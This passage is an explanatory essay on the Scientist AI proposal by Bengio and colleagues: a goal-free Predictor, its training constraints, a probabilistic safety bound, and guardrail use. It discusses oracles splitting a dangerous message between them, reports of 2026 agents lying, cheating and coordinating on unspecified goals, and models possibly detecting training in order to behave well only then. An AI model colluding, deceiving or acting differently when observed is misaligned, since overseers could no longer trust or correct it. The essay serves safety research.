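In these designs, people decide what a goal-seeking system can gain. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and his colleagues want to train a system that has no goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) introduced their proposal, Scientist AI, as a trustworthy system that could help researchers and act as a guardrail on other AI agents. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out how it might work and how safe it would be.

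The central part is a *Predictor*, which takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. Its target is the *Bayesian posterior*, the probability that an ideal reasoner would reach after weighing a broad set of theories against the data.

An ordinary language model learns to continue human writing, and Bengio and colleagues think it may pick up human drives, such as self-preservation, in the process. They would therefore rewrite the training data first, keeping measurements, proofs and program outputs as facts and turning nearly everything else into a record that somebody said something. The supplier's note that its alloy is sound would become "On 3 March the supplier stated that its alloy is sound", and whether the alloy is sound would remain a separate question.

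Suppose that, given the cracks, the engineers think a batch is equally likely to be sound or bad. The supplier calls all sound batches and 80% of bad ones "sound". A model that imitates the supplier would write "sound" 90% of the time, but the probability that a batch is sound when the supplier says so is only about 56% (0.5 divided by 0.9). Scientist AI is meant to give the 56% figure.

The training must also be *consequence-invariant*. Developers fix the dataset in advance and never reward, rank or select a version of the Predictor according to what happens when people use its answers. They also must not choose between two versions by comparing their errors after release. The Predictor can still forecast the effects of an answer, including its own, but those effects cannot influence its training.

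#### The safety argument and its weak points

Training might still produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues limit that chance with the bound

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

All possible Predictors are grouped by how far their answers are from the ideal ones. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

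The argument depends on whether both numbers are small. Bengio and colleagues consider only harms that need many coordinated errors, and think that few Predictors would make the necessary errors by chance. In their example, a Predictor has to wrongly approve a chatbot's harmful messages 100 times for each of 100 users. If each error has a 1% chance and the errors are independent, the chance of all 10,000 is 10^−20,000.

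They call this figure illustrative, and the theorem does not assume that errors are independent, but the chance depends heavily on whether they are. If one mistaken belief produced all 10,000 errors, the chance could be as high as 1 in 100. Bengio and colleagues reply that, whatever causes the errors, a pattern that keeps a harmful plan going is rare among patterns with the same total error, and no training signal points towards it. They also acknowledge that nobody can compute C or R in practice. Searching for dangerous Predictors could prove that an estimate of R is too low, but finding none would not prove the estimate right.

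The bound also does not cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, or harm from a single wrong answer, such as telling an engineer that a hot furnace is safe to enter.

Because the Predictor only estimates probabilities, other software has to turn its estimates into useful work. A guardrail would withhold any answer whose predicted risk was too high, so users would sometimes get no answer. *AI Safety* (2026) describes an agent that proposes installing a software patch and a separate layer that allows it only if the Predictor's risk estimates are within fixed limits. The paper recommends adding other, partly independent checks. Bengio and colleagues say their guarantee does not cover agents built around the Predictor, although such agents would do much of the work customers pay for.

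#### What exists by late 2026

Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to build Scientist AI. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a favourable magazine article from November 2026, reports that LawZero started with $40 million from donors and plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. Scientist AI would first be used as a guardrail on other companies' models.

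The parts published so far are mostly theory. Bengio and colleagues specify what rewriting the data must achieve but do not provide a finished method. The Predictor would also need to be trained from scratch, because a model that has already learned to imitate people might have absorbed the drives the design is meant to avoid. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip company Nvidia had donated computing resources, which LawZero would use to train and evaluate core components at scale.

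LawZero's research page lists experiments on existing language models but no test of a trained Scientist AI. The page omits the July paper, so there may be unpublished or unlisted tests. Still, the public evidence does not yet show that the design works or how its accuracy would compare with that of an ordinary model.

### Does training produce the intended motive?

Armstrong and O'Rourke assume an oracle that maximises the reward they define, and Cohen and colleagues assume a system that maximises reward only within the current episode. Developers cannot directly give today's models such a goal. They reward behaviour, and training produces a system that behaves well enough to earn the reward but may have a different goal.

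A developer can also unknowingly restore the incentive to influence people by keeping the systems that perform best, as in the tests by Krueger and colleagues. If a company kept the counterfactual oracle whose *published* forecasts came true most often, it would be rewarding influence again. The ban on choosing versions by their results after release is meant to prevent this. But a commercial developer would find the ban hard to follow, because following it would mean ignoring some of the best evidence about which version customers find useful.

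Even perfect rules about rewards do not reveal what a system has learned, so Bengio and colleagues add an *Explainer*, which proposes the intermediate statements behind an answer. The Predictor gives each statement a probability, and those probabilities determine the answer, so an explanation that did not support its conclusion would count as an error in training. People could inspect the steps for signs of a hidden aim. Bengio and colleagues admit this solves only part of the problem, because the system might hold information it never expresses in words.

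Another complication is that a system that recognised it was in training could behave as its designers intended only during training. In a LawZero experiment, researchers disturbed the internal activity of language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, and the models could easily detect which sentence had been affected. Given examples, the models could also learn to distinguish two kinds of disturbance, one of which developers have used in training. The researchers discuss whether a model could use such a signal to recognise that it is in training.

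### Several oracles at once

An oracle that has no reason to manipulate people when it runs alone may gain one when other oracles are running. Suppose people believe that any message of up to 5 bits is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so the answer needs 10 bits. They ask one low-bandwidth oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. Each half comes from a safe list of 32 messages, but nobody has checked all 1,024 combinations. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that the two oracles could each supply half of a dangerous message and both benefit when people act on it.

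The oracles would not need to communicate if each could predict what the other would write. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose checking the first half, rewarding the first oracle and shutting it down before starting the second. This works only if people can check half an answer, and it forces them to ask one question at a time, which a company that answers millions of questions a day could not do.

Counterfactual oracles have a similar problem. If the casting company hides the forecast for one region but publishes the forecasts for neighbouring regions, quick deliveries in those regions may draw customers away from the hidden one. The hidden region's orders then depend on what the other oracles wrote. Hiding all the forecasts together would fix this, but the company would have no forecasts to use that quarter.

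In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio writes that the agents of 2026 coordinated towards goals that nobody had specified. These agents could take many actions and shared a message board, so their behaviour is weak evidence about oracles that give one answer and shut down. But it does show that developers should not assume separate copies will act independently. Bengio and colleagues leave open whether their safety argument holds when several Predictors interact.

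### Can a prediction about people be neutral?

A system without any motive to influence people will still influence them when they act on its answers. Suppose a company asks how many parts its customers will order. A counterfactual oracle forecasts 10,000, the number they would order if there were no forecast. Scientist AI would treat publishing the forecast as an action and predict its effects. It could report that publishing 10,000 would lead to orders of 15,000, and that 20,000 is the only forecast that would come true once the company had acted on it.

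Some questions have more than one forecast that would be accurate once published. Suppose a supplier's customers will leave if they hear that it will probably go bankrupt, and it will go bankrupt if they leave. A published forecast of either a 90% or a 10% chance of bankruptcy could then be accurate. Bengio and colleagues would have ordinary software outside the Predictor choose between such forecasts, using written rules that people can inspect, such as preferring the forecast with less predicted harm. If no forecast would be accurate once published, as when drivers always avoid the road that an app recommends, the software could publish the one that comes closest.

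They argue that this keeps the Predictor free of hidden goals, because people choose the rule and the Predictor only supplies the probabilities. That is an advantage over a system that learns which forecast to prefer from its effects. But the influence then comes from the rule. Someone has to decide whether harm to the supplier counts for more than harm to customers who stay with it, and the published forecast will help determine which of them loses money.
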